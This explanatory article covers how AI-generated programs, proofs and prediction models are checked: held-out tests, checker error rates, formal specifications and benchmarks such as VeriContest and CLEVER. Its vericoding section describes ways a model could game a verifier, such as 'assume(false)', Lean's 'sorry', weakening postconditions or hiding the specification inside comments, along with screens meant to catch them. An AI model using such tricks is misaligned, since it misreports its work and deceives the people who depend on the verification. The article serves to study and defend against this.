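# Domain-specific verification of AI outputs: software proofs, held-out tests and their limits

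## What it takes to check an AI output

Checking an AI output means finding out whether a specific program, proof, statistical model, analysis or recommendation that an AI system produced is correct. The methods available depend on the field. Programmers can run a program on trial inputs and sometimes prove mathematically that it does what they asked for on every input. Medical researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. The problem is older than AI. Alan Turing asked in 1949 how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right", and Galois' *Formal methods + AI*, an essay from a software research company, treats this as the founding question of formal methods, the branch of computing that uses mathematics to analyse what programs do.

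Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can also run code and use other software) delivers two programs. One sorts a list of numbers. The other is a statistical model that scores a pregnant woman's risk of preterm birth (delivery before 37 weeks) from measurements of her vaginal bacteria. Both run without an error message, and someone has to decide whether to use them.

The sorting routine's task fits in one sentence: return the items it was given, all of them and no others, in ascending order. Testing every case is impractical, since ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders and twenty in more than two quintillion, but a short argument covers them all. Suppose the routine starts with an empty list, which is already in order, and inserts the items one at a time, each at its correct place. Each insertion adds one item, loses none, and keeps the list in order, so the list is in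 order after any number of insertions. The argument doesn't depend on which numbers are being sorted, so it also holds for lists that nobody has tested.

No such argument exists for the preterm model, because whether a woman delivers early is a fact about her pregnancy that can't be deduced from the model's code or the definition of preterm birth. A programmer could still prove some things about the model, for instance that its score always lies between 0 and 1. But a doctor wants to know whether the high scores go to the women who deliver early, and finding that out requires data about women. Galois gives the similar example of a network that reads road signs. To prove it correct, someone would first have to write down which arrangements of pixel values make a stop sign and which make a tree. The preterm model therefore has to be checked with a held-out test, which scores the finished model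 on women whose deliveries are on record and whose data played no part in building or choosing it.

The preterm model has a real counterpart. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to write code for prediction tasks from earlier public competitions, including one on preterm birth. The organisers of that competition gave teams data on 1,268 women from nine studies and kept back data on 148 women from two unpublished datasets for testing (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023, *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*). Such tests are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random woman who delivered preterm above a random woman who did not. Guessing at random scores 0.5. The best AI-written model scored 0.57, against 0.58 for the median human team and 0.68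 for the best, though the human teams could use extra data and several tries. Someone who had read only the university's news report, *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* (Gadye, 2026), would have expected a higher score. The headline better fits the task of estimating the age of a placenta, where an AI-written model had a typical error of 1.12 weeks, against 1.24 for the best human team.

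A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof-checking program, a set of tests or a human reviewer. A held-out score becomes a checker once someone sets the score a model must reach. Every checker needs an oracle, a source of the right answer to compare with the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, explains the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. You can only judge whether that is correct if you know that a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400. The oracle for the sorting routine is the one-sentence requirement, and the oracle for the preterm model is the birth records, which were not available until the pregnancies ended.

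### The requirement, the purpose and the system

Checking an AI output can mean asking whether the output meets its stated requirement, whether that requirement is the right one, or whether the system that produced the output is reliable in general. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its stated requirements and "validation" for checking that those requirements are the right ones. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page for engineers, describe verification of a trained model as producing evidence that it will keep meeting its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. They add that someone who knows the application has to turn the intent behind the requirements into explicit tests and properties. Later checks will not catch a mistake made at that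 step. Suppose a clinic wants its patients' surnames in alphabetical order, but the requirement orders letters by their computer codes, which put all capitals before all small letters. An AI agent's sorting routine can provably meet that requirement and still file "de Vries" after "Zhou", where the receptionist will not look.

The preterm model raises the same issue. The competition had two targets, delivery before 37 weeks and delivery before 32, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other. Which target matters more depends on what doctors can do with a warning, and a test set contains no information about that. Different engineers or users may also have different ideas of the right result. For this reason, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each piece of software has a single true oracle.

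Medical researchers and engineers use the word "validation" differently. Golob and colleagues call their data on 148 women a validation dataset, but engineers would describe comparing a model's predictions with those women's deliveries as verification.

One output is weak evidence of how reliable a system is. A proof that one sorting routine is correct doesn't show that the next one the agent writes will be correct. Sarwal and colleagues gave their best language model the same prompts three more times. It completed the same share of tasks, seven in eight, but the accuracy of the fitted models varied because the code used a different kind of model or a different way of tuning it. They conclude that a single attempt is not enough to judge what a language model can do.

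The reverse inference, from a good record to the output at hand, is just as weak. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, compare an agent with a laboratory analyser. A laboratory tests its analyser against reference standards once and then trusts the readings, which is reasonable because the task stays fixed and the standards represent it. An agent that works on research questions gets a different task with every call. Until someone finds a way to test such an agent once and for all, people have to check each output.

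### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, points out that ordinary software tests make both errors. The more common names, "false positive" and "false negative", can be confusing because papers use them in opposite ways. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use "false positive" for a wrong program that passes its tests, while *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failure recorded as a pass.

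How strongly a pass indicates that an output is right depends on how often the checker passes wrong outputs, how often it rejects right ones, and how many of the outputs are wrong. For example, a checker might catch 90% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of right ones in a batch of 1,000.

| Of 1,000 outputs | If 30% are wrong | If 90% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 665 | 95 |
| Right but rejected (false rejection) | 35 | 5 |
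| Wrong but accepted (false acceptance) | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong and rejected | 270 | 810 |
| All accepted outputs | 695 | 185 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.3% | 48.6% |

In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones and *r* the rate at which it rejects right ones, then

wrong share of accepted outputs = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

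In both columns, the checker divides the odds that an output is wrong by 9.5, from 3:7 to 30:665 and from 9:1 to 90:95. But an accepted output is fairly safe to rely on in the 30% column and close to a coin toss in the 90% column. To get the wrong share on the hard tasks down to 4.3%, the checker would have to catch about 99.5% of wrong outputs instead of 90%. So a checker with a good record on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

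The sum assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, but they may well rise. This assumption is weakest when the checker is another AI system. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for work in economic theory, warns that a flawed step will go unnoticed if both the producing model and the checking model accept it. It also notes that when a checker fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed.

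### Trying again until something passes

Many AI systems keep producing attempts until the checker accepts one. Retrying compensates for false rejections, since the system gets another chance to submit a right answer, but it doesn't correct false acceptances.

In an example with 200 tasks and the checker from the table, the system gets 30% of its attempts wrong on 100 easy tasks and 90% wrong on 100 hard ones. After one attempt at each task, the checker has accepted 88 outputs, of which 12 (14%) are wrong. If the system then retries every rejected task until an output passes, all 200 tasks end with an accepted output, and about 53 of those (26%) are wrong. The share of wrong outputs rises because those accepted on the first attempt came mostly from easy tasks, and the retries add more from hard ones. Assuming that attempts are independent, retrying does not change the chance that an accepted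 output is wrong on any single task. On a task that the system cannot do at all, this checker will still accept a wrong output after ten attempts on average.

Stroebl and colleagues used a benchmark's ordinary tests to check AI-written solutions to short programming exercises, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger hidden set of tests, which they took as the truth. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, and weaker models had more of them. If a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and fewer of these exercises would be hard for newer ones, but the argument applies to any system and any checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs.

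Mathematics gives similar results. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-mark solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. When the study's small language models had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, the experts found 28% of the accepted solutions wrong. The figure was 35% with three or four attempts and 49% with five to eight. (The 49% is close to the figure in the table only by coincidence.) Some of the faulty solutions were what the paper calls "lucky guesses", which reach the right answer by broken logic.

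Measuring a checker's false acceptances requires a second, better checker, because a poor one misses some of them and makes the first look more accurate than it is. When Rao and colleagues, in the same experiment, had two language models re-mark the solutions in place of the experts, the models judged only 24% and 13% of the solutions in the hardest group to be wrong.

### When people are the checker

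Checking an output can take much less work than producing it. Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a completed grid takes one look at each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a program can then check line by line. Scoring a preterm-birth model on 148 women is a small calculation once their deliveries are on record. In each case, somebody has already supplied the oracle, or standard of correctness, and a machine can apply it. Lotz and Wenzel therefore expect the largest gains from AI agents where people can fix a criterion in advance and test against it automatically.

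The saving disappears when a person has to check the output by reading it. The language models that Sarwal and colleagues tested took between a few seconds and two minutes to write a page of analysis code, and nobody checks a page of unfamiliar analysis that fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out in 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier size. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

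The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such figures leave out defects nobody has found yet. The company replaced much of one checker with another, and they did not measure the new checker's rate of false acceptance.

The pressure on human review is greatest at the companies that build AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They want independent auditors to ask the people responsible to explain their work without AI help, and to halt the work if those people cannot. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and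 Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company StrongDM, by contrast, rules out human code review in its instructions to its agents.

People are still needed to check an AI's output even when they no longer read it. Lotz and Wenzel observe that in software, people move from reviewing individual lines of code to deciding whether a test, perhaps one that the agent wrote for itself, tests the right thing.

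## Stating what a program must do

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write down what "correct" means in a language precise enough for a machine to process. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines this specification as a representation of a program's intended behaviour in a formal language. It gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, and the conditions the function must satisfy. Preconditions restrict the inputs the function has to handle, and postconditions state how the result must relate to the input.

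A function that returns the largest number in a list has the precondition that the list contains at least one number, because an empty list has no largest number. The caller must ensure this. If the caller passes an empty list, any result meets the specification.

The postcondition takes more care to write. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition only requires a result of at least 0, so the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still meet it. A machine can prove that a function returning 0 for every list meets this condition. The condition is also too strict for lists of only negative numbers. The largest number in [−4, −2] is −2, so a correct function would fail.

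A better attempt is "no element exceeds the result". That rules out 0 for [5, 3, 7] but accepts 100. Adding "the result is in the list" rules out 100.

| Postcondition, for the list [5, 3, 7] | 0 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| No element exceeds the result | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The result is in the list | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
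| No element exceeds the result, and the result is in the list | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

For a list *a* with *n* elements and a result *r*, the full specification is:

- precondition: *n* ≥ 1
- postcondition: *a*[*i*] ≤ *r* for every position *i*, and *a*[*i*] = *r* for at least one position *i*.

The postcondition allows exactly one result for every non-empty list. Suppose two numbers, *r* and *s*, both met it. Since *r* is in the list, it can't exceed *s*, and since *s* is in the list, it can't exceed *r*, so they are the same number. The specification doesn't prescribe a method for finding that number, so the programmer can choose one.

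Mistakes in the precondition also matter. Without the precondition, no program could meet the specification, because the result must be in the list and an empty list contains nothing. If the precondition instead required a list of exactly one number, a function that returns the first element would be provably correct but useless on [5, 3, 7]. If the precondition contradicted itself, no input would satisfy it, so every program would meet the specification.

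*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, includes a test that runs a sorting routine on randomly generated lists and checks that no element of the output is greater than the next. A routine that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The test omits the other half of the sorting requirement, that the routine returns all the items it was given and no others. Checking that every number in the input also occurs in the output would not be enough, since a routine could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

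### Verified programs with little to verify

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that tries to prove that each function meets its postcondition. If a function has no postcondition, the verifier still proves smaller properties, such as that every loop ends and that the code never reads past the end of a list. It then reports success just as it would for a function with a full specification.

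Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens. They reproduced an earlier pipeline (a fixed sequence of model calls and software tools) in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at every exercise in three collections of programming problems. They counted successes at three levels. Level 1 requires only that the verifier accepts the program. Level 2 requires at least one postcondition, whatever its content. Level 3 requires a postcondition that refers to a condition the pipeline defined in a separate specification.

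| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1, share of attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt. It contains a function without a postcondition and some expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure, not the pipeline, whose designers never meant it to prove more.

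The 1.9% needs careful reading because a specification can fail level 3 without being empty. A complete postcondition written directly into the function, such as the one for the largest number above, would fail because it refers to no separate definition, while a separately defined condition that is always true would pass. The level 2 figure is more informative. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved nothing general about their results.

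Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, which rejects any program that fails level 3. They ran it on two sets of Rust programming exercises and then applied hidden tests, which the pipeline had not seen. On the first set, MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed the hidden tests (11.48%). The second set consists of puzzles from the website LeetCode and belongs to a benchmark that Xie, Pawagi and colleagues describe in *VeriContest* (2026). On that set, 229 of 1,545 fully verified programs failed (14.82%).

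A weak specification could explain these failures, but so could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the software that runs the tests, or in the expected answers. Vempaty and colleagues did not trace individual failures to their causes, so the two percentages do not measure how often specifications were weak.

Passing the hidden tests doesn't show that a program's specification is correct either. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed them on the LeetCode puzzles, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's own checks, which test the specification as well. Most of the 1,316 therefore seem to have had a specification that was wrong or incomplete by VeriContest's standard.

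### Testing a specification

An audit of *CLEVER* (2025) suggests that trying to prove a program correct exposes about half of the faults in its specification. *CLEVER* is a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written reference specifications in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can check. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents work through all 161 problems and argue for any fault they found. The audit concluded that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong and that one more entry had a faulty helper definition. The benchmark's authors reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

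An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless wrote programs for 34 of those 81 entries and proved that they met the faulty specifications. Its success rate was highest for specifications that demanded too little, as expected, since a weaker requirement is easier to meet. It succeeded on 13 of those 17 entries, compared with 21 of the other 64.

A more direct test is to run the specification on answers known to be right or wrong. The specification is too strict if it rejects a right answer, as "at least 0" rejected −2, and too loose if it accepts a wrong one. For most of VeriContest's 1,006 problems, an AI agent drafted the specification and at least two human experts reviewed it. Xie and colleagues then converted 854 of the postconditions into programs and ran them on a median of about 270 right and 2,610 wrong answers per problem. Sixty postconditions accepted a wrong answer. One was for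 finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the correct output is −1 twice if the number is absent. It accepted the positions −9 and −8.

(Papers use conflicting terms for the two faults. Xie and colleagues call a specification "sound" if every correct program satisfies it and "complete" if no incorrect one does. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark in Lean, swaps the two words.)

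Made-up wrong answers may not resemble those that faulty programs produce. Mutation testing gets more realistic ones by introducing small faults into a correct program. For the largest-number function, the correct program might store the first element, go through the rest of the list, and replace the stored number whenever a greater one appears.

- If the comparison is reversed, the function returns 3 for [5, 3, 7]. "The result is in the list" accepts that answer, so on its own it is too weak.
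- If the function starts from 0 instead of the first element, it returns 0 for [−4, −2]. "No element exceeds the result" accepts that.
- If "greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to", the result never changes, and a correct specification should accept the altered program.

The full postcondition rejects the first two programs and accepts the third. Xie and colleagues asked a language model for five subtly broken versions of each program, added small automatic edits, and kept only outputs that differed from the correct program's. They also altered some correct outputs directly to reach the planned number of wrong ones. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) similarly scores postconditions for 420 functions from 121 real software projects by how well they separate defective code from correct code.

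Tests of this kind don't work for every specification. The postconditions that Xie and colleagues could not convert often contained a claim about infinitely many values, which no program can check one by one. Someone has to read those, and it helps to translate them back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. In one VeriContest exercise, a program must work out how to use up a given number of tomato and cheese slices, or return an empty list if that can't be done. The original postcondition translates back as "if the result has two entries, the slices can be used up". A program could satisfy this by returning an empty list even when a solution exists. The corrected version replaces "if" with "exactly when". The translator, whether a person or a model, should not see the request first, because someone who knows the intended meaning may add the missing condition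 without noticing.

A second reader who did not write the specification is useful for the same reason, and disagreement between readers helps locate faults. Two experts reviewed every precondition in VeriContest and gave different verdicts on 13 of the 1,006. All 13 needed correction, and the review found only one other fault. The experts also disagreed on 21 of the 152 postconditions that no program could test, of which 10 were faulty. Across all these methods, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. Experts had already reviewed the 60 that failed on wrong answers, spending about seven minutes per problem.

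Automatic tests alone would also have missed many flawed specifications. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested *CLEVER*'s specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18, while the audit found 80. A language model's review alone is not enough either. Bursuc and colleagues had models translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust), then used another language model to compare the translations with the originals. People who inspected a random sample still found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

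### How well models write specifications

Xie and colleagues gave ten language models the plain-language description of each VeriContest problem and one attempt to write the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 57.16% correct. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.56%. The same three models scored between 94% and 98% when asked to write the program instead. Newer models have since come out, and the test allowed no corrections, so these figures probably understate what an agent can do now.

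For someone relying on such a specification, the type of error matters more than the total number. Verus reports syntax errors at once, and these made up 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures. The other failures looked like usable specifications but did not match the reference. They made up about 12% of all attempts, or roughly one in six of the specifications without syntax errors, and most had a faulty precondition. For Claude Opus 4.7, more than half of the specifications without syntax errors did not match the reference.

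One of Claude's attempts shows that a proof can succeed even when the specification requires almost nothing of the program. Xie and colleagues asked Claude for a specification, a program and a proof for the exercise about first and last positions. The program was correct and passed every test, and Verus accepted the proof, so neither check revealed that the specification was too weak. Its only postcondition was that the result has two entries, which a program that always answered "4 and 2" would also meet.

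Results on *CLEVER* look better, though they are harder to interpret. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best system wrote a specification it could prove equivalent to the reference for only 3 of 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues' Claude agent did so for 67 over three rounds of prompting. The agent judged that it had written at least one valid specification for 159 (98.8%).

Much of the gap between 67 and 159 comes from faulty references, since a correct specification can't be equivalent to an incorrect one. Some comes from ambiguous problem descriptions. For example, one problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. For 13 problems, the agent never matched a sound reference because its specifications followed a different but defensible reading. A low score can therefore reflect a fault in the benchmark or an unclear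 request. The 98.8% figure is also open to question because it depends on the agents' judgement. Sosso and colleagues inspected that judgement, but the benchmark's developers confirmed only the verdicts on its references.

Both benchmarks use short, self-contained exercises, and there is less evidence from larger software. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports an earlier experiment on Defects4J, a collection of several hundred real bugs in Java projects. Postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some missed by an established tool that infers such conditions automatically. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the rate is out of date, but results on exercises with one function and a clear description would not have predicted it.

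### When the specification is a theorem

A mathematical theorem written in Lean, like a program's specification, may not mean what its author intended. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but a reader has to check that the statement has the intended meaning. Even a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Sosso and colleagues found faults caused by this kind of truncation in four of *CLEVER*'s reference specifications.

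*CLEVER* also contains a theorem whose formal statement differs from the question its authors wanted to ask. To score a model's specification *P* against the reference *Q*, the benchmark asks for a proof that the two are equivalent. It states this as

∀*f*. (∀*x*. *P*(*f*, *x*)) ↔ (∀*x*. *Q*(*f*, *x*)).

One possible test of whether specifications *P* and *Q* are equivalent is that any program *f* meets *P* on all inputs exactly when it meets *Q* on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, they pass this test even when their requirements differ.

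Let *P* be the specification for finding the largest number in a list and *Q* the one for finding the smallest, both without the precondition that the list is non-empty. Both require the result to be in the list, which is impossible when the list is empty, so no program meets *P* or *Q* on all inputs. Two false statements count as equivalent in logic, so it is true of every program that it meets *P* if and only if it meets *Q*. A short proof can therefore show that the two specifications are equivalent, even though finding the largest number and finding the smallest are different tasks.

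The Claude agent proved two theorems of this empty kind during the audit, for problems 67 and 160. Lean was right to accept both proofs. The fault lay in the statement, and Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time:

∀*f*. ∀*x*. *P*(*f*, *x*) ↔ *Q*(*f*, *x*).

In the example, this version is false, as it should be, because a program that returns 7 for [5, 3, 7] meets *P* on that list but fails *Q*. Another proposed remedy is to require a working program for each specification, which would show that the specification can be met.

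### How manageable the risk is

In the blog post *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification) into ordinary software engineering. He argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense proofs, because the proof checker rejects them and the model tries again. He accepts that the difficulty then moves to the specification, but thinks AI agents could help by translating between plain and formal language. Subtleties might get lost in translation, though he writes that "this seems like a manageable risk".

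The best evidence for his view comes from Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026). In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, they restated 1,007 of VeriContest's specifications in the notation of their own verifier. An ordinary translation program handled 768, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other 239. The researchers tested the restated specifications on the benchmark's right and wrong answers, which settled 658 cases. Agents compared the rest with the originals, but for 178 of these they checked only a sample of 40. The checks found no wrong or weakened specifications. Because the researchers built the verifier themselves, an independent replication would be useful.

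But that experiment started from specifications that experts had already corrected. Translating one formal language into another leaves little room for interpretation, while Kleppmann's risk arises earlier, when a plain-language request is turned into a formal specification. At that step, VeriContest needed 132 corrections and about half of *CLEVER*'s references were faulty. People wrote the *CLEVER* references, so careful human authorship is not enough to avoid the problem. The proof checker cannot catch a faulty specification either, because it only checks whether the proof is valid. If one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, and retries until the verifier accepts, this process may even favour weak specifications, since those are the easiest to prove.

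For short functions the risk looks manageable, provided that someone tests the specification on wrong answers and a second person reads it. Each method caught faults that the other had missed. Whether people will do that work depends partly on how much of it there is. Kleppmann considers a specification far quicker to write than a proof. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a complicated application, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Both claims can be true, since they compare the specification with different things. In VeriContest the median specification has 26 lines, the median program 33 and the median proof 94. On problems of that size, a reviewer who reads the specification instead of the code would save only a few lines.

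## Proving that generated code meets its specification

A correctness proof has to cover every allowed input, although a loop may run twice or two million times. As in the sorting argument earlier, the way around this is to find a statement that stays true however often the loop has run. This program returns the largest number in a list:

```
r := a[0]
k := 1
while k < n:
    if a[k] > r:
        r := a[k]
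    k := k + 1
return r
```

List positions start at 0. The variable *k* counts the elements the program has processed so far, and *r* holds the largest of them. The specification is the same as before: for a list *a* of length *n* ≥ 1, no element exceeds the result, and the result is in the list.

A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop's test, `k < n`. This loop has the following invariant:

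- 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n*
- no element among the first *k* exceeds *r*
- *r* equals one of the first *k* elements.

For the list [5, 3, 7], the program reaches the test three times:

| *k* | *r* | Elements seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

The invariant is true in each row, but that is only one list. A proof for all lists has to meet three obligations.

1. The invariant holds at the start. The program has set *k* to 1 and *r* to *a*[0], which exists because the precondition rules out an empty list. It is the only element seen so far, and *r* equals it.
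2. Each pass through the loop keeps the invariant true. Suppose it holds and *k* < *n*, so there is a next element, *a*[*k*]. If *a*[*k*] is greater than *r*, the program stores it in *r*. The earlier elements were no greater than the old *r*, so they can't exceed the new one. If *a*[*k*] is not greater, *r* stays the same and still equals one of the earlier elements. In both cases the invariant holds for the first *k* + 1 elements, and *k* + 1 ≤ *n* because *k* was less than *n*.
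3. At the end, the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop stops when *k* is no longer less than *n*, and the invariant rules out *k* > *n*, so *k* = *n*. The first *k* elements are now the whole list, so no element exceeds *r*, and *r* is in the list.

The proof must also show that the loop ends. The number of unseen elements, *n* − *k*, starts at *n* − 1 and falls by one on each pass, and the loop stops when it reaches 0. This argument is necessary because a loop whose body did nothing would also meet the three obligations. It would keep the invariant true, but the function would never return on a list of two or more numbers.

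Each of the two harmful faults in the mutation example breaks one of these arguments. Starting *r* at 0 can make the invariant false before the loop runs, and reversing the comparison can make it false after a pass through the loop.

The proof can also fail on a correct program if the invariant is too weak. The statement "*r* is in the list" is true on every pass, but at the end it gives only half of the postcondition. The proof writer must find an invariant that is both true and strong enough, and longer programs need many. In VeriContest, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, the median proof contains 12 loop invariants and 17 further assertions.

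### Two ways for a machine to check the proof

In Dafny, the programmer writes the invariant beside the loop, and |*a*| stands for the length of the list:

```
while k < |a|
  invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
  invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> a[j] <= r
  invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < k && a[j] == r
```

Dafny turns each obligation into a logical formula and hands it to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether certain formulas can be satisfied. The solver searches for an exception. For the case where *a*[*k*] is greater than *r*, an exception to the "no element exceeds" part would need all of the following to be true:

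- *a*[*j*] ≤ *r* for every *j* < *k*
- *a*[*k*] > *r*
- *a*[*j*] > *a*[*k*] for some *j* ≤ *k*.

No list satisfies all three conditions. In the last line, *j* can't equal *k*, because a number doesn't exceed itself, and it can't be less than *k*, because then *a*[*j*] ≤ *r* < *a*[*k*]. Once the solver establishes that there is no counterexample, Dafny counts the obligation as proved. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

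Lean is a proof assistant in which a proof is an explicit object, called a proof term, that contains every step of the reasoning. People and AI systems usually build the term with tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "use induction". A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term. A loop in the code becomes a function that calls itself, and the loop's invariant becomes a statement to prove by induction.

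In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) describes the choice between a solver and a proof assistant as a trade-off between automation and range. With a solver, the largest-number program needs only the three invariant lines above. A proof assistant requires more steps but allows a wider range of mathematical reasoning.

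The two kinds of tool also fail differently. Dafny and Verus report which obligation they could not prove, such as that a loop maintains its invariant. The program may be wrong, the invariant may be wrong or too weak, or the solver may have missed a valid argument. Sometimes the solver runs out of time, which is not evidence for or against the program. Lean displays the exact statement left to prove and the facts available to prove it. The user can fill the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the statement with a warning, so a file that compiles may still contain an unfinished proof.

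Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that AI systems should use proof assistants. He created the proof assistant Lean, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also created Z3, the solver behind Dafny. He objects that solver proofs are brittle, since a new solver version or a logically equivalent rewording of the specification can break a proof that worked before. He adds that independently written kernels can re-check a Lean proof, while Serbanuta and colleagues note that a pass from Verus can't be re-checked outside Verus.

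The evidence contradicts his further claim that a solver's pass or fail "gives AI nothing to learn from". Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its failed Verus proofs and the error messages, and let it try again. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate was 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. Ten independent attempts without the messages reached only 20.5%, so the messages evidently helped.

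According to a 2026 presentation by the Lean project, proof assistants have not scaled well at generating proof obligations for large programs. Lean's developers have rebuilt the part of Lean that does this. In the presentation's preliminary results, a Dafny-style verifier that used to run about three times slower than Dafny is now faster on 24 of 27 test programs.

### Generate, screen, verify, repair

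An AI system can write the program, the invariants and the rest of the proof, and then use the verifier's messages to correct them. Bursuc and colleagues call this "vericoding" when the starting point is a formal specification. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The language model receives a file that contains the specification and marked gaps. It returns text for each gap, which may be program code, helper functions or parts of the proof.
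2. A script screens the text for known ways of getting around the verifier.
3. The text goes into the file, and Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the result.
4. If the text passes both the screen and the verifier, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in all (ten for a set of problems about arithmetic on very large numbers).

The screen is necessary because verification languages let users assume things without proof, which is useful in unfinished work but also allows cheating. After the line `assume(false)`, the verifier accepts every later claim, because anything follows from a false statement. Lean's `sorry` has a similar effect. A model could also replace the postcondition with "true", so the procedure doesn't let it edit the specification. A subtler trick would be to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later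 one, which would hide the specification between them from the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this but never saw it happen.

A search for suspicious words can miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Serbanuta and colleagues used a stricter test for their Lean proofs. The theorem had to match the original byte for byte, and Lean had to report that the proof used no axioms beyond the three standard ones. That report covers everything the proof depends on, so it would also reveal a `sorry` inside a helper theorem.

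Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 specifications in September 2025. After quality checks, they kept 10,868 for their experiments. They reported 4,006 Lean tasks separately because those specifications were weaker. The main results cover nine models from 2025.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |

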